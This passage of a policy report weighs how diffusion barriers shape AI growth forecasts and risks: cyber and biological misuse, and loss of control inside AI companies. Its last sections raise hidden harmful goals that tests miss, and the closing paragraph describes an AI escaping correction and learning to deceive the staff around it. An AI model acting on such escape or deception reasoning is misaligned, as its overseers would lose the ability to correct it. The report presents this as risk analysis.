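*GATE* has nothing like Korinek and colleagues' diffusion input, though. It assumes that a single planner runs the whole economy and puts AI to work wherever that raises output, without waiting for a hospital to reorganise or a licensing board to agree. Epoch AI says it may later add bottlenecks such as rules that stop AI from replacing lawyers or judges. For the risks in this report, the model is therefore more useful for exploring physical barriers than institutional ones. Not all of its assumptions favour fast growth, since it holds all technology outside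 AI constant.

In Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, published in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, AI does AI research, so it improves faster as it gets better. *GATE* lets society speed up AI progress by spending more on research, but AI doesn't do the research itself. Sarma and colleagues explain that the results of Davidson's model depend mostly on how quickly AI can take over research tasks and how many it can eventually do. Under a wide range of assumptions, AI goes from slightly speeding up research to being able to replace human researchers in a few years rather than decades.

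Slow adoption elsewhere would hardly delay this feedback loop, which runs mainly inside AI companies. But Davidson's result depends on very uncertain guesses about research automation, and Sarma and colleagues note that nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested the model. Under many of the model's settings, the economy also changes substantially before AI reaches full human level, so the effects would not be confined to laboratories.

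### What double-digit growth would require

Korinek and colleagues find double-digit growth only in their extreme scenario. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think such growth is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, even though they accept that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening. They consider 4 to 5% growth a much more reasonable baseline for advanced economies.

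Moll and Imas recommend asking how much richer people will be in 15 years before guessing a growth rate. Doubling income in 15 years takes growth of 4.7% a year, more than twice the recent American rate. Growth of 16.6% a year would make people ten times richer in 15 years and 100 times richer in 30. Moll and Imas have also bet that growth in American GDP per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

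They argue that double-digit growth needs all five of these assumptions to hold:

1. Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things AI automates.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

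The first assumption is that diffusion barriers are weak. The second concerns the same bottleneck from the buyer's side. If AI makes legal advice and accounting almost free, households will spend almost nothing on them, and making them even cheaper will add little to GDP. Households will spend the savings on things AI hasn't made cheap, such as land, work too messy to automate, or the company of a human nurse. Growth will then depend on how fast those other things improve.

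The third assumption concerns a worry that *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* traces to the writer Martin Ford. The people who lose their wages to automation are also the customers for mass-market products. If their spending collapses, firms have little reason to build more factories, however productive they would be.

People who expect explosive growth reasonably reply that full automation would remove a normal limit on growth. Growth normally slows because economies can build more machines but can't quickly produce more workers, so each extra machine adds less than the last. If AI and robots can do all the work, companies can build more workers too. In the illustration, s approaches 1 and output grows without limit. Moll and Imas concede that a textbook growth model with ordinary-looking numbers can then produce an explosion.

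The reply also weakens several of the five assumptions. Consumers don't have to buy everything, because firms building robots and data centres buy from each other, and governments buy weapons. Explosive progress in research isn't strictly necessary either, since Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario reaches 15.4% growth with almost no contribution from research and no new robots. The claim that a single year of double-digit growth needs all five assumptions is therefore too strong.

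But that scenario also supports Moll and Imas in one respect. Its growth comes from a sudden, one-time rise in how much cognitive work people hand over to AI, with diffusion going from 10% to 60% in three and a half years. Once AI is doing all the cognitive work it can, physical work becomes the bottleneck. Sustained double-digit growth probably needs robots that can do most physical jobs and whose numbers double in perhaps a year or two.

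The two sides disagree mainly about when AI will be able to do the last and most awkward tasks, and whether people will let it. On present evidence, 4 to 5% seems a sensible central guess for the next few years of diffusion. "Extremely unlikely" seems too confident for the period to about 2040, since several forecasters now expect AI to match the best human experts well before then. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites one review of the arguments that gives roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI becomes able to replace human labour broadly.

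### What forecasters expect if AI progress is rapid

Karger and colleagues asked five groups about AI and the American economy: academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions), and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected growth of 2.5% a year. Typical official and private forecasts are 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

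The survey then asked what would happen under three levels of AI capability in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can write a good literature review and do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of those that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere people can drive. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. It does years of research in months or days, outperforms every freelance programmer and paralegal, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory in the world.

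These scenarios specify what AI can do, at no more than human cost and with at least human reliability, but not how many people use it. Karger and colleagues reminded respondents that regulation, social norms and the difficulty of fitting AI into organisations could delay its use. A low growth forecast in the rapid scenario therefore can't simply mean that the forecaster doubts the technology.

The forecasts were still low. If AI progressed rapidly, the experts expected growth of about 4% a year, and the economists, taken separately, expected 3.5%. The experts expected 55% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, down from 62% now, and attributed about half of the fall, or roughly ten million jobs, to AI. These would be large changes, but the United States had similar growth rates after the Second World War.

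To see how much friction 4% growth implies, suppose it lasts for 20 years when growth would otherwise have been 2%. The economy ends up about 1.47 times as large as it would have been. In the illustration, with an AI that can do 80% of tasks, this means about 22% adoption if all displaced workers move to other tasks, and about 40% if none do. Both figures seem low for a technology that is as cheap and reliable as a person and has been available for two decades.

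However, 4% could also result from high adoption. If σ is 0.25 and displaced workers don't move to other tasks, 86% adoption gives the same result, because the tasks still done by humans limit output so tightly. The forecasters may also have relied too much on history. Their reasons included past growth rates and earlier general-purpose technologies, but no earlier technology could do most of what people do.

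Karger and colleagues also found that most of the experts' disagreement about the long run came from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy. The experts didn't agree much more when they were told how capable AI would be, so they didn't differ mainly about how fast it would improve. The range of the economists' forecasts was wider under rapid progress. Differences within each group were also larger than differences between groups, so the disagreement isn't simply between economists and AI companies.

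The survey predates most of the AI progress of 2026, which affects how to read its probabilities, such as the 61% chance that the average economist gave to moderate or rapid progress by 2030. The forecasts under rapid progress are much less affected because they already assume that capability. Better AI since the survey is a reason to think the rapid scenario more likely, but not in itself a reason to change the 4% forecast.

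### A 69-year gap that may not be a lag

An older survey seems to show an even larger effect of barriers. In 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median researcher gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but a 50% chance of full automation of labour only by 2116.

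The survey told respondents to think about feasibility rather than adoption for both questions, and it defined full automation as the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The 69 years therefore shouldn't be treated as an adoption lag, although Sarma and colleagues encourage this reading when they say that the later date requires economic deployment as well as capability. An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task, they should be able to do every occupation, and the second date shouldn't be later than the first.

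The gap therefore seems to come mostly from the wording. Perhaps "every task" makes people think of test questions, and "every occupation" of surgeons, plumbers and teachers. Respondents may also have thought about adoption even though the survey told them not to. The dates were also unstable. In the previous year's survey the medians were 2060 and 2164, so the date for full automation became 48 years earlier in one year.

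This evidence is too weak to justify putting a 69-year lag into a risk model. The survey is also a reason to read other forecasts with caution, because the same researchers can sound like optimists or sceptics depending on whether the question mentions tasks or jobs.

### Why a GDP forecast is not a risk forecast

Most of these models leave out the dangers of AI, so their forecasts of modest growth don't imply that the danger is modest. Korinek and colleagues explicitly exclude catastrophic risks. Their extreme scenario describes how rich the country would be in 2030 if no catastrophe had occurred, without estimating the chance of avoiding one.

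GDP also gives little weight to uses of AI that occupy a small part of the economy. Suppose only AI companies use a new model, and it makes 0.1% of the economy's tasks free and unlimited. In the illustration, output rises by 0.1 to 0.2%, which is too small to distinguish from ordinary revisions to the statistics. Yet those tasks could include all the research needed to build a much more powerful successor. A criminal group that used the same model to attack a power grid would add even less to GDP before the attack.

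Where a harm does depend on wide use of AI, its size can vary greatly at similar levels of GDP, so a government worried about unrest would learn much more from unemployment estimates than from GDP estimates. In the extreme scenario, changing how fast wages adjust kept GDP between 29% and 37% above the path without AI, but unemployment among cognitive workers ranged from 2.6% to 24%.

Slow growth doesn't by itself show that risk is low either. An economy might grow at 4% because hospitals and courts adopt AI cautiously, or because firms adopt it everywhere and cyberattacks destroy much of what it adds. Moll and Imas's fourth assumption allows for the second case, in which high risk lowers the growth forecast.

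## Misuse when attackers and defenders face different barriers

Most institutional barriers slow down people who follow rules. A criminal who uses AI to break into a hospital's computers needs no licence, insurance or procurement process, but the hospital may need all three before it can install an AI system to defend itself. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy slowly, but they write in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. Their relative calm about misuse therefore depends on how well defenders can respond.

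The exposure window is the time during which attackers can use a new ability and defenders can't yet stop them:

exposure window = defenders' lag − attackers' lag

Both lags start on the day the ability becomes available. If the result is zero or less, the defenders are ready in time and there is no window. Suppose defenders need 12 months and attackers need one:

| Change | Defenders' lag (months) | Attackers' lag (months) | Exposure window (months) |
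|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| Both lags halve | 6 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Only the attackers' lag halves | 12 | 0.5 | 11.5 |
| Only the defenders' lag halves | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Both lags grow by six months | 18 | 7 | 11 |

Shortening both sides' delays by the same proportion helps defenders, because their delays are longer. Slowing both sides by six months only moves the window of exposure to a later date. A barrier therefore reduces misuse only if it slows attackers, and it adds risk if it slows only defenders. If a hospital adds a three-month review to every purchase of security software, it stays exposed for three months longer, even if the review is meant to improve safety.

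Harm depends on how long the window lasts, how many people attack, and how much damage each can do. The attackers here are people, although AI agents can also do harm without a human attacker.

### How quickly organisations fix software flaws

Software companies and researchers list publicly known security flaws in a shared catalogue, where each entry is called a CVE. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws.

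Once a software flaw is public, an attacker has to write code to take advantage of it (an exploit) and find somebody who hasn't installed the fix. The defender has to notice the flaw, wait for a fix, check that it doesn't break anything else and install it on every affected machine. A hospital can't sensibly skip the check, because a bad update could stop its scanners. Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to see what was wrong.

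A Verizon study of more than 13,000 organisations, reported by CyberScoop, found that the median time to fully fix a flaw rose from 32 days to 43. The organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers already exploit, down from 38% the year before. CPO Magazine points out that Verizon's data end in October 2025, so AI developments in 2026 can't explain the decline.

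The typical organisation also had about 50% more of these flaws to fix than the year before, when the median was 11. Multiplying each median by the share fixed suggests that it fixed roughly 4.2 flaws in the earlier year (38% of 11) and 4.3 in the later one (26% of 16.5). Organisations seem to have fixed about as many flaws as before, though they had more to fix. If so, finding more flaws will not make them safer until they can also fix more.

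Attackers are getting faster. According to VulnCheck, the median time between a flaw's publication and its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Defenders remain exposed even though their median time to install a fix is shorter, at 43 days, because half of all fixes take longer than that and an attacker needs only one unfixed machine. The fastest attackers also take far less than 80 days. The security company CrowdStrike found that where demonstration code for an attack was public, 88% of attacks began within 48 hours of the code's publication. If that code appears on the same day as the flaw, an organisation that takes 43 days to install the fix has an exposure window of about 41 days.

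In June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to deal with the most dangerous flaws within three days. Deadlines for flaws already under attack had mostly been 14 to 21 days. If an attacker needs two days to exploit a flaw, an agency that meets its deadline would be exposed for at most one day, down from 12 to 19. But 陳 (2026), in *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*, reports that agencies have 180 days to adopt the new system fully, and it does not apply to hospitals, schools or private firms.

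### AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give defenders a head start. Selected companies and open-source projects (which publish their code for anyone to use) can use Anthropic's Mythos model to search their software for flaws. Anthropic also runs its own searches and reports what it finds to the people who maintain each project.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is a hostile review of Glasswing's results. By 2 November, Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings and marked 217 as fixed. Over the previous two months, it had gained 11,813 findings and only 15 fixes.

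The comparison is too harsh, because most of the findings had never reached a maintainer. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's figures against Anthropic's dashboard. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, and the maintainers had published fixes for 629 of them, including some whose reports they never answered. That is about 12% of the reported flaws, whereas 217 out of 37,966 is 0.6%. The ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and quietly fix in their own products. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, which may explain some of its tone.

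Even on Anthropic's figures, seven out of eight reported flaws had no published fix. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that the company had found more than 29,000 candidates but had enough people to review only about 6,000. Its new service sends unreviewed reports to projects that ask for them, which leaves more of the checking to the maintainers. By early November, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 such published reports, confirmed six as minor flaws, and not yet assessed the other nine.

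Some of the 4,458 reported flaws without a fix may therefore be harmless or not flaws. But maintainers, many of them volunteers, have to spend hours on each report to find out.

The number of findings marked as duplicates rose from two to 1,670 in the same two months. VulnCheck attributes this to delays, since the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix the flaw first. This is good news if the other person reports the flaw, but it also shows that keeping a flaw private doesn't stop others from discovering it, and an attacker with a similar model could do so too.

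### Why attackers exploit so few flaws

VulnCheck counts 1,363 exploited flaws for 2026 so far, about 1.4% of the total, and says the share has been stable. If attackers could exploit only a fixed number of flaws each year, the share should have halved when the number of flaws doubled. If AI had removed all the difficulty of attacking, the share should have risen.

The simplest explanation is that attackers want only a small fraction of flaws, and that AI-assisted searches find roughly the usual proportion of flaws that are useful to them. A flaw is rarely worth an attacker's time if few people use the program or if outsiders can't reach the flaw over the internet. If so, attackers are held back mainly by a lack of flaws worth exploiting, and this barrier weakens as researchers publish more of them. When the number of published flaws doubles and the share that attackers exploit stays the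 same, the number of exploited flaws roughly doubles too. The share may also rise later, since half of the flaws that attackers exploit are first exploited at least 80 days after publication.

AI could also be making exploits easier to write while adding many trivial flaws to the catalogue, so that the two effects cancel out. Google's figures give some reason to doubt that AI is adding many trivial flaws. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that researchers are finding fewer low-risk flaws than before, while disclosures of high-risk ones rose from 131 in January to 350 in August.

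Google counts far fewer exploited flaws than VulnCheck, but its count also rose, from 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month between January and August 2026. Zero-days, which attackers exploit before a fix exists, rose only from 8 to 11 a month. If Google's total includes the zero-days, the rest rose from 2.5 to 7 a month. These numbers are small, but they suggest that most of the growth is in attacks that a faster defender could have prevented.

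Lack of skill still seems to hold back some attackers. VulnCheck's staff had reviewed more than 17,800 published exploits and write-ups by mid-August, and Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, writes that fake AI-written exploits have become common for well-known flaws. When the team rejects a submission on the code-sharing site GitHub, it is usually because the submission contains no exploit code. This is decent evidence that amateurs with a chatbot often fail, but not much evidence about spies and professional criminals, who have good reason not to publish their work.

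### Replacing the world's encryption

Some defences take much longer to install than a software fix. A large enough quantum computer could break the public-key encryption that protects most internet traffic. The US standards agency NIST asked researchers for quantum-resistant replacements in 2016 and published its first three standards in August 2024. In 2022 the US government set 2035 as the target for moving its own systems to quantum-resistant cryptography.

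Replacing encryption methods is slow because encryption is built into bank cards, satellites, factory machines and old programs whose authors have retired. Both ends of a connection also have to support the new method before either can drop the old one.

Attackers can start before they have a quantum computer, by recording encrypted messages now and decrypting them later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca is known for a simple way to work out whether this is a problem, which amounts to:

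years of exposure = years the data must stay secret + years the replacement takes − years until attackers can decrypt it

Suppose a hospital needs ten years to replace its encryption, attackers will have a suitable quantum computer in 15 years, and patients' records must stay secret for 20 years. Even if the hospital starts now and finishes five years before the computer arrives, a record sent just before the switch will be exposed for 20 + 10 − 15 = 15 years, so hospitals that wait for the computer before starting will start far too late.

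The difficulty of building a quantum computer is a physical barrier that protects people because it limits attackers. AI could weaken that barrier by finding a mathematical shortcut that needs a much smaller quantum computer, or none. If that reduced the 15 years to five, the exposure would rise to 25 years. AI can also help defenders, for example by finding old encryption in a company's programs, but it can't replace the chip in a satellite.

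### Laboratory barriers to biological misuse

In biology, physical barriers do limit attackers, because making a biological weapon takes materials, equipment and hands-on skill as well as information. Suppliers can refuse to sell the materials, large purchases leave records, and a beginner's experiments often fail for reasons that no manual explains. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists but still failed to make an effective biological weapon.

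AI companies' safety frameworks, which describe how they will handle severe risks, account for these barriers mostly by asking how much a model helps someone get past them. For example, a model reaches the lower of the two biological thresholds in OpenAI's 2025 framework if it meaningfully helps novices create a known threat. If a model reaches a threshold, the company is supposed to add stronger safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did so for models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out such help. The companies did not wait for proof that a novice could succeed in a laboratory.

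It is hard to tell from the frameworks how much protection companies expect laboratory barriers to provide. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies and gave each less than 25% for defining how much risk the company would accept. Thresholds often use words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Two companies could therefore reach opposite decisions from the same laboratory evidence without either breaking its own rules.

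The best such evidence comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete, without human guidance, tasks that model the work of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them access to both the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, and the other 76 access to the internet only. The models ran without the companies' usual misuse filters.

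Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of these rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by about three quarters. A trial would need roughly 300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

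Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks, which gives a more precise estimate, though they chose this analysis after the trial. The combined estimate suggests that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of people with AI than without it reached the step. Both groups nevertheless named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

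AI helps novices much more when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI multiplied novices' odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and their accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. The two studies used different tasks, so their results aren't directly comparable, but we would expect this contrast if hands-on skill were a barrier.

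Some of the contrast also arises because the AI in the laboratory trial often gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as passing a planning step that needs only a computer. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 went on to use a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate at the hands-on step was therefore up to 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count.

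The people who planned correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, so 41% is probably too high for novices in general. But the 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found. Part of what looked like a physical barrier in 2025 was an ability the models lacked, and repeating the trial with current models could give quite different results.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, go further and call laboratory inexperience a weak security strategy. They point out that thousands of students learn basic techniques every year, in days or weeks, and that only the judgement needed to solve unfamiliar problems takes years. This is persuasive about basic skills, but the number of people who can do routine laboratory work is not evidence that such work is enough to make a weapon, and Aum Shinrikyo's failure suggests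 that it often isn't.

Better planning still raises the risk of misuse when the laboratory barrier is strong. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of novices can make a workable plan and 10% of those can carry it out, so 0.5% succeed overall. If AI raises the share who can make a workable plan to 17%, and 10% of those can still carry it out, 1.7% succeed. The barrier keeps that rate low, but it is more than three times the rate without AI.

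### Restricting models or strengthening defences

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should rely mainly on resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, rather than on keeping capable models from people who would misuse them. Nuclear nonproliferation has worked to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make. AI has no equivalent, and Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that models anyone can download or pay to use are at most a few months behind the best ones. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to license models, ban the release of some and perhaps control what researchers publish. They expect the restrictions needed to grow with every new model, and a single breakthrough that made training cheap could still defeat them all.

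Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that defenders have coped with this kind of change before. Fuzzers are programs that bombard software with unusual inputs until it crashes, and for years they have found flaws on a scale no human could match. Attackers and defenders could both download them, but defenders made them a core part of their work and could use them more effectively because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to pay for similar work in schools, hospitals and power grids. In biology, they recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA and keeping track of dangerous materials. These measures slow attackers whether or not they use AI.

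The main difficulty is that resilience also has to spread. A company can withhold a model with one decision, but thousands of hospitals have to install their own defences, and they face the same tight budgets, old equipment and slow procurement that delay their use of AI for anything else. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption is slow, we should expect defences to arrive slowly too. They admit that resilience needs many institutions to act together and that the US federal government is bad at organising this.

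Restrictions can give defenders some of the time they lack. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the period before a dangerous ability spreads an "adaptation buffer" and argues that society should use it to prepare. In the earlier example, where defenders lag by 12 months and attackers by one, a restriction that delays attackers by six months reduces the window from 11 months to five. Better defences that halve the defenders' lag also reduce it to five. Doing both closes the window, because defenders are then ready after six months and attackers after seven.

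But the restriction must not also apply to defenders. If a company withholds a model from everyone for six months, defenders who need that model also start six months late, and the window is as long as before. Glasswing avoids this by giving defenders early access, but its backlog shows that a head start can achieve little when too few people are available to check and repair the code.

Governments could reduce the backlog fastest by paying for defences that a few organisations can install for everyone else. A browser maker can fix a flaw on hundreds of millions of computers with one automatic update, and DNA suppliers can screen orders without any action by hospitals. A school with an old server and no security staff benefits much less from this, because somebody still has to replace it.

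## Loss of control inside AI companies, before wide adoption

Loss of control can begin with the AI itself, whereas misuse requires a person who wants to do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor think slow deployment gives people time to prevent loss of control. In passages the AI Futures Project quotes from their essay, they argue that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, so the speed of progress in AI methods is "not directly relevant" to AI's impacts.

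A bank that wants an AI to approve loans might start with small loans in one city. Auditors check the AI's decisions before the bank expands its use, software flags unusual decisions as they happen, and staff step in when something looks wrong. Other banks can see the results before they buy the system. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend a growing share of their jobs controlling AI. If the system takes 20 years to spread, most banks will never have relied on its early versions.

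### The adopters who matter most

The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, replies that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious adopters, such as hospitals, although the boldest ones will set the pace. *AI 2027* depends mostly on AI companies, governments and armed forces. The project accepts that AI faces more barriers in industry, especially where using it requires building robots or refitting factories.

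The evidence about governments and armed forces is thin. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. It also cites contracts worth $800 million that the US Defense Department signed with four AI companies in 2025. But the 51% includes both light and heavy users, and an army can sign a contract years before it depends on the product.

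The argument is much stronger for AI companies. Their staff don't have to buy the model or wait for a regulator to approve it. They already know how to use it and can reorganise their work around it. A company that speeds up its research may also overtake its rivals. Loss of control could therefore begin when the only people relying on a new model are a few thousand employees of the company that made it.

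### Adding the risk from internal use

The effect of this on a risk model is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 10% chance that wide deployment leads to loss of control, and a 5% chance that internal deployment does. If the two are independent:

total risk = 1 − (1 − risk from wide deployment) × (1 − risk from internal deployment)

| | Wide deployment | Internal deployment | Total |
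|---|---|---|---|
| No barriers | 10% | 5% | 14.5% |
| Barriers cut the wide risk by 80% | 2% | 5% | 6.9% |
| Safeguards cut the internal risk by 80% | 10% | 1% | 10.9% |
| Both | 2% | 1% | 3.0% |

The barriers reduce the total risk by about half. Most of the remaining risk comes from internal deployment, and a 5% risk would remain even if barriers stopped wide deployment completely. The barriers also change which precautions are most valuable. Safeguards inside the company remove a quarter of the total risk without barriers, but more than half of the risk that is left with them.

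Independence means that whether one kind of deployment leads to disaster has no bearing on whether the other would. The two risks are probably not independent, because the same flaw in training could cause both disasters. If the risks overlapped as much as possible, the total would equal the larger of them, which is 10% without barriers and 5% with them. If the two disasters could never happen together, the total would be the sum of the risks, which is 15% without barriers and 7% with them. In both cases, barriers cut the total roughly in half.

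A more important assumption in the table is that the internal risk stays at 5% when barriers slow everyone else. If customers adopt AI slowly, a company may have more chips for its own research, and the internal risk could rise. That risk would have to reach about 13% to cancel the whole benefit of the barriers. But a company with fewer customers also has less money to buy chips, which could lower the risk.

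### How far AI has automated AI research

Internal use is most dangerous if AI does much of the research with little supervision, because a flawed model could then help build its successor. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark worries that today's alignment techniques, which are meant to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend, may stop working as AI improves itself, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. If each new model has a 1% chance of acquiring a harmful goal that tests miss, the chance that this happens at least once in ten generations is nearly 10%. If AI doubles the pace of research, those ten generations take half as long, and people have half the time to study each model.

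AI can already do long pieces of technical work alone. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) measures this by time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

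Models are weaker at research that depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Companies train models largely by rewarding correct answers, which is difficult when it takes months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice.

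The horizons themselves are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that the doubling time changes by less than 10% under different methods, but that the horizons could be 2.3 times too long or too short. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) raises the more serious objection that, at an 80% success rate, estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times longer than the tasks AI manages in OpenAI's real internal work and 41 times longer than those it manages at Google.

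If real-work horizons also doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 18 months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon has grown much more slowly than in the forecasts, so the delay may be longer and still increasing.

Task length is only an indirect measure of whether AI speeds up research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company's models were improving roughly twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models.

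Doubling overall progress would require a much larger increase in the work that researchers get done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that better software is only one source of progress, alongside more computing power for training. Software progress may therefore have to be two to three times as fast. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, then assumes roughly that:

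speed of software progress = √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, making software progress two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times as much labour. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times, which weakly supports that estimate.

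The formula implies an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1 between labour and computing power, so enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. If σ were 0.5 and the two mattered equally, even unlimited labour would only double the speed of software progress, and Anthropic would already be near that limit. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check how much this physical barrier limits progress.

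### Why automation need not cause an explosion

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* uses a scale of several levels to chart how far AI has automated the company's research. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year.

In a September 2026 note, Narayanan objects that a company can delegate tasks to AI without fully automating them, and can automate tasks without making progress faster. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they release products only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether users are better off. Researchers who rely on similar models may also pursue the same ideas. Level 5, the chart's highest level, was still at 0%. Even if AI did every task that people can specify, Narayanan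 expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produce about eight times as much code as before. But Anthropic calls that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, as Techzine's *Anthropic's AI fearmongering isn't what it appears to be* notes.

METR's assessment, published after Narayanan's note, is decent evidence that automation has sped up progress at one company, but much weaker evidence of an explosion. Progress could settle at twice its old pace if new ideas become harder to find as quickly as AI becomes better at finding them.

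Narayanan also considers the human bottleneck useful, because people who do the work between tasks can notice problems and intervene. This protects everyone only while companies keep those people, and companies racing each other have a reason to remove them. Narayanan accepts that a process with no people in it could upset the balance of control, and calls such a process a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses.

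So far the danger appears to be low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Whether AI must learn from real-world use

If AI can't become dangerous without experience of the outside world, diffusion barriers would also slow the growth of risk inside AI companies. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that AI gets good only at what it can practise. Programmers have put enormous amounts of code online, but most other text describes work without recording how people did it. Reading biographies of presidents, for example, gives a model no practice at winning elections.

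Learning more from each example doesn't help if there are no examples, and some information, such as how many customers will buy a new product, doesn't exist until somebody acts. Researchers in a data centre also can't tell whether their simulated voters behave like real ones. Even in coding, project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench's automatic graders. Reed therefore expects an isolated laboratory to build AI that does very well on the laboratory's own tests but disappoints everywhere else. He thinks the growing attention to internal deployment may be misplaced.

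The AI Futures Project answers that some teenagers drive passably after 10 or 20 hours of practice, and sees no reason why AI should always need more experience than people do. AI companies also have contact with the outside world. ChatGPT alone has a few hundred million conversations a day, which a model that learned efficiently might use.

Reed's argument is persuasive about running a company or a country, but it is less reassuring about loss of control, because an AI could escape correction with a much narrower set of skills. It would need to write code, understand AI research and find security flaws, and companies can let it practise all three in their own data centres. Deceiving people is harder to practise there, but a model that works with hundreds of employees every day would get some feedback on what they notice.

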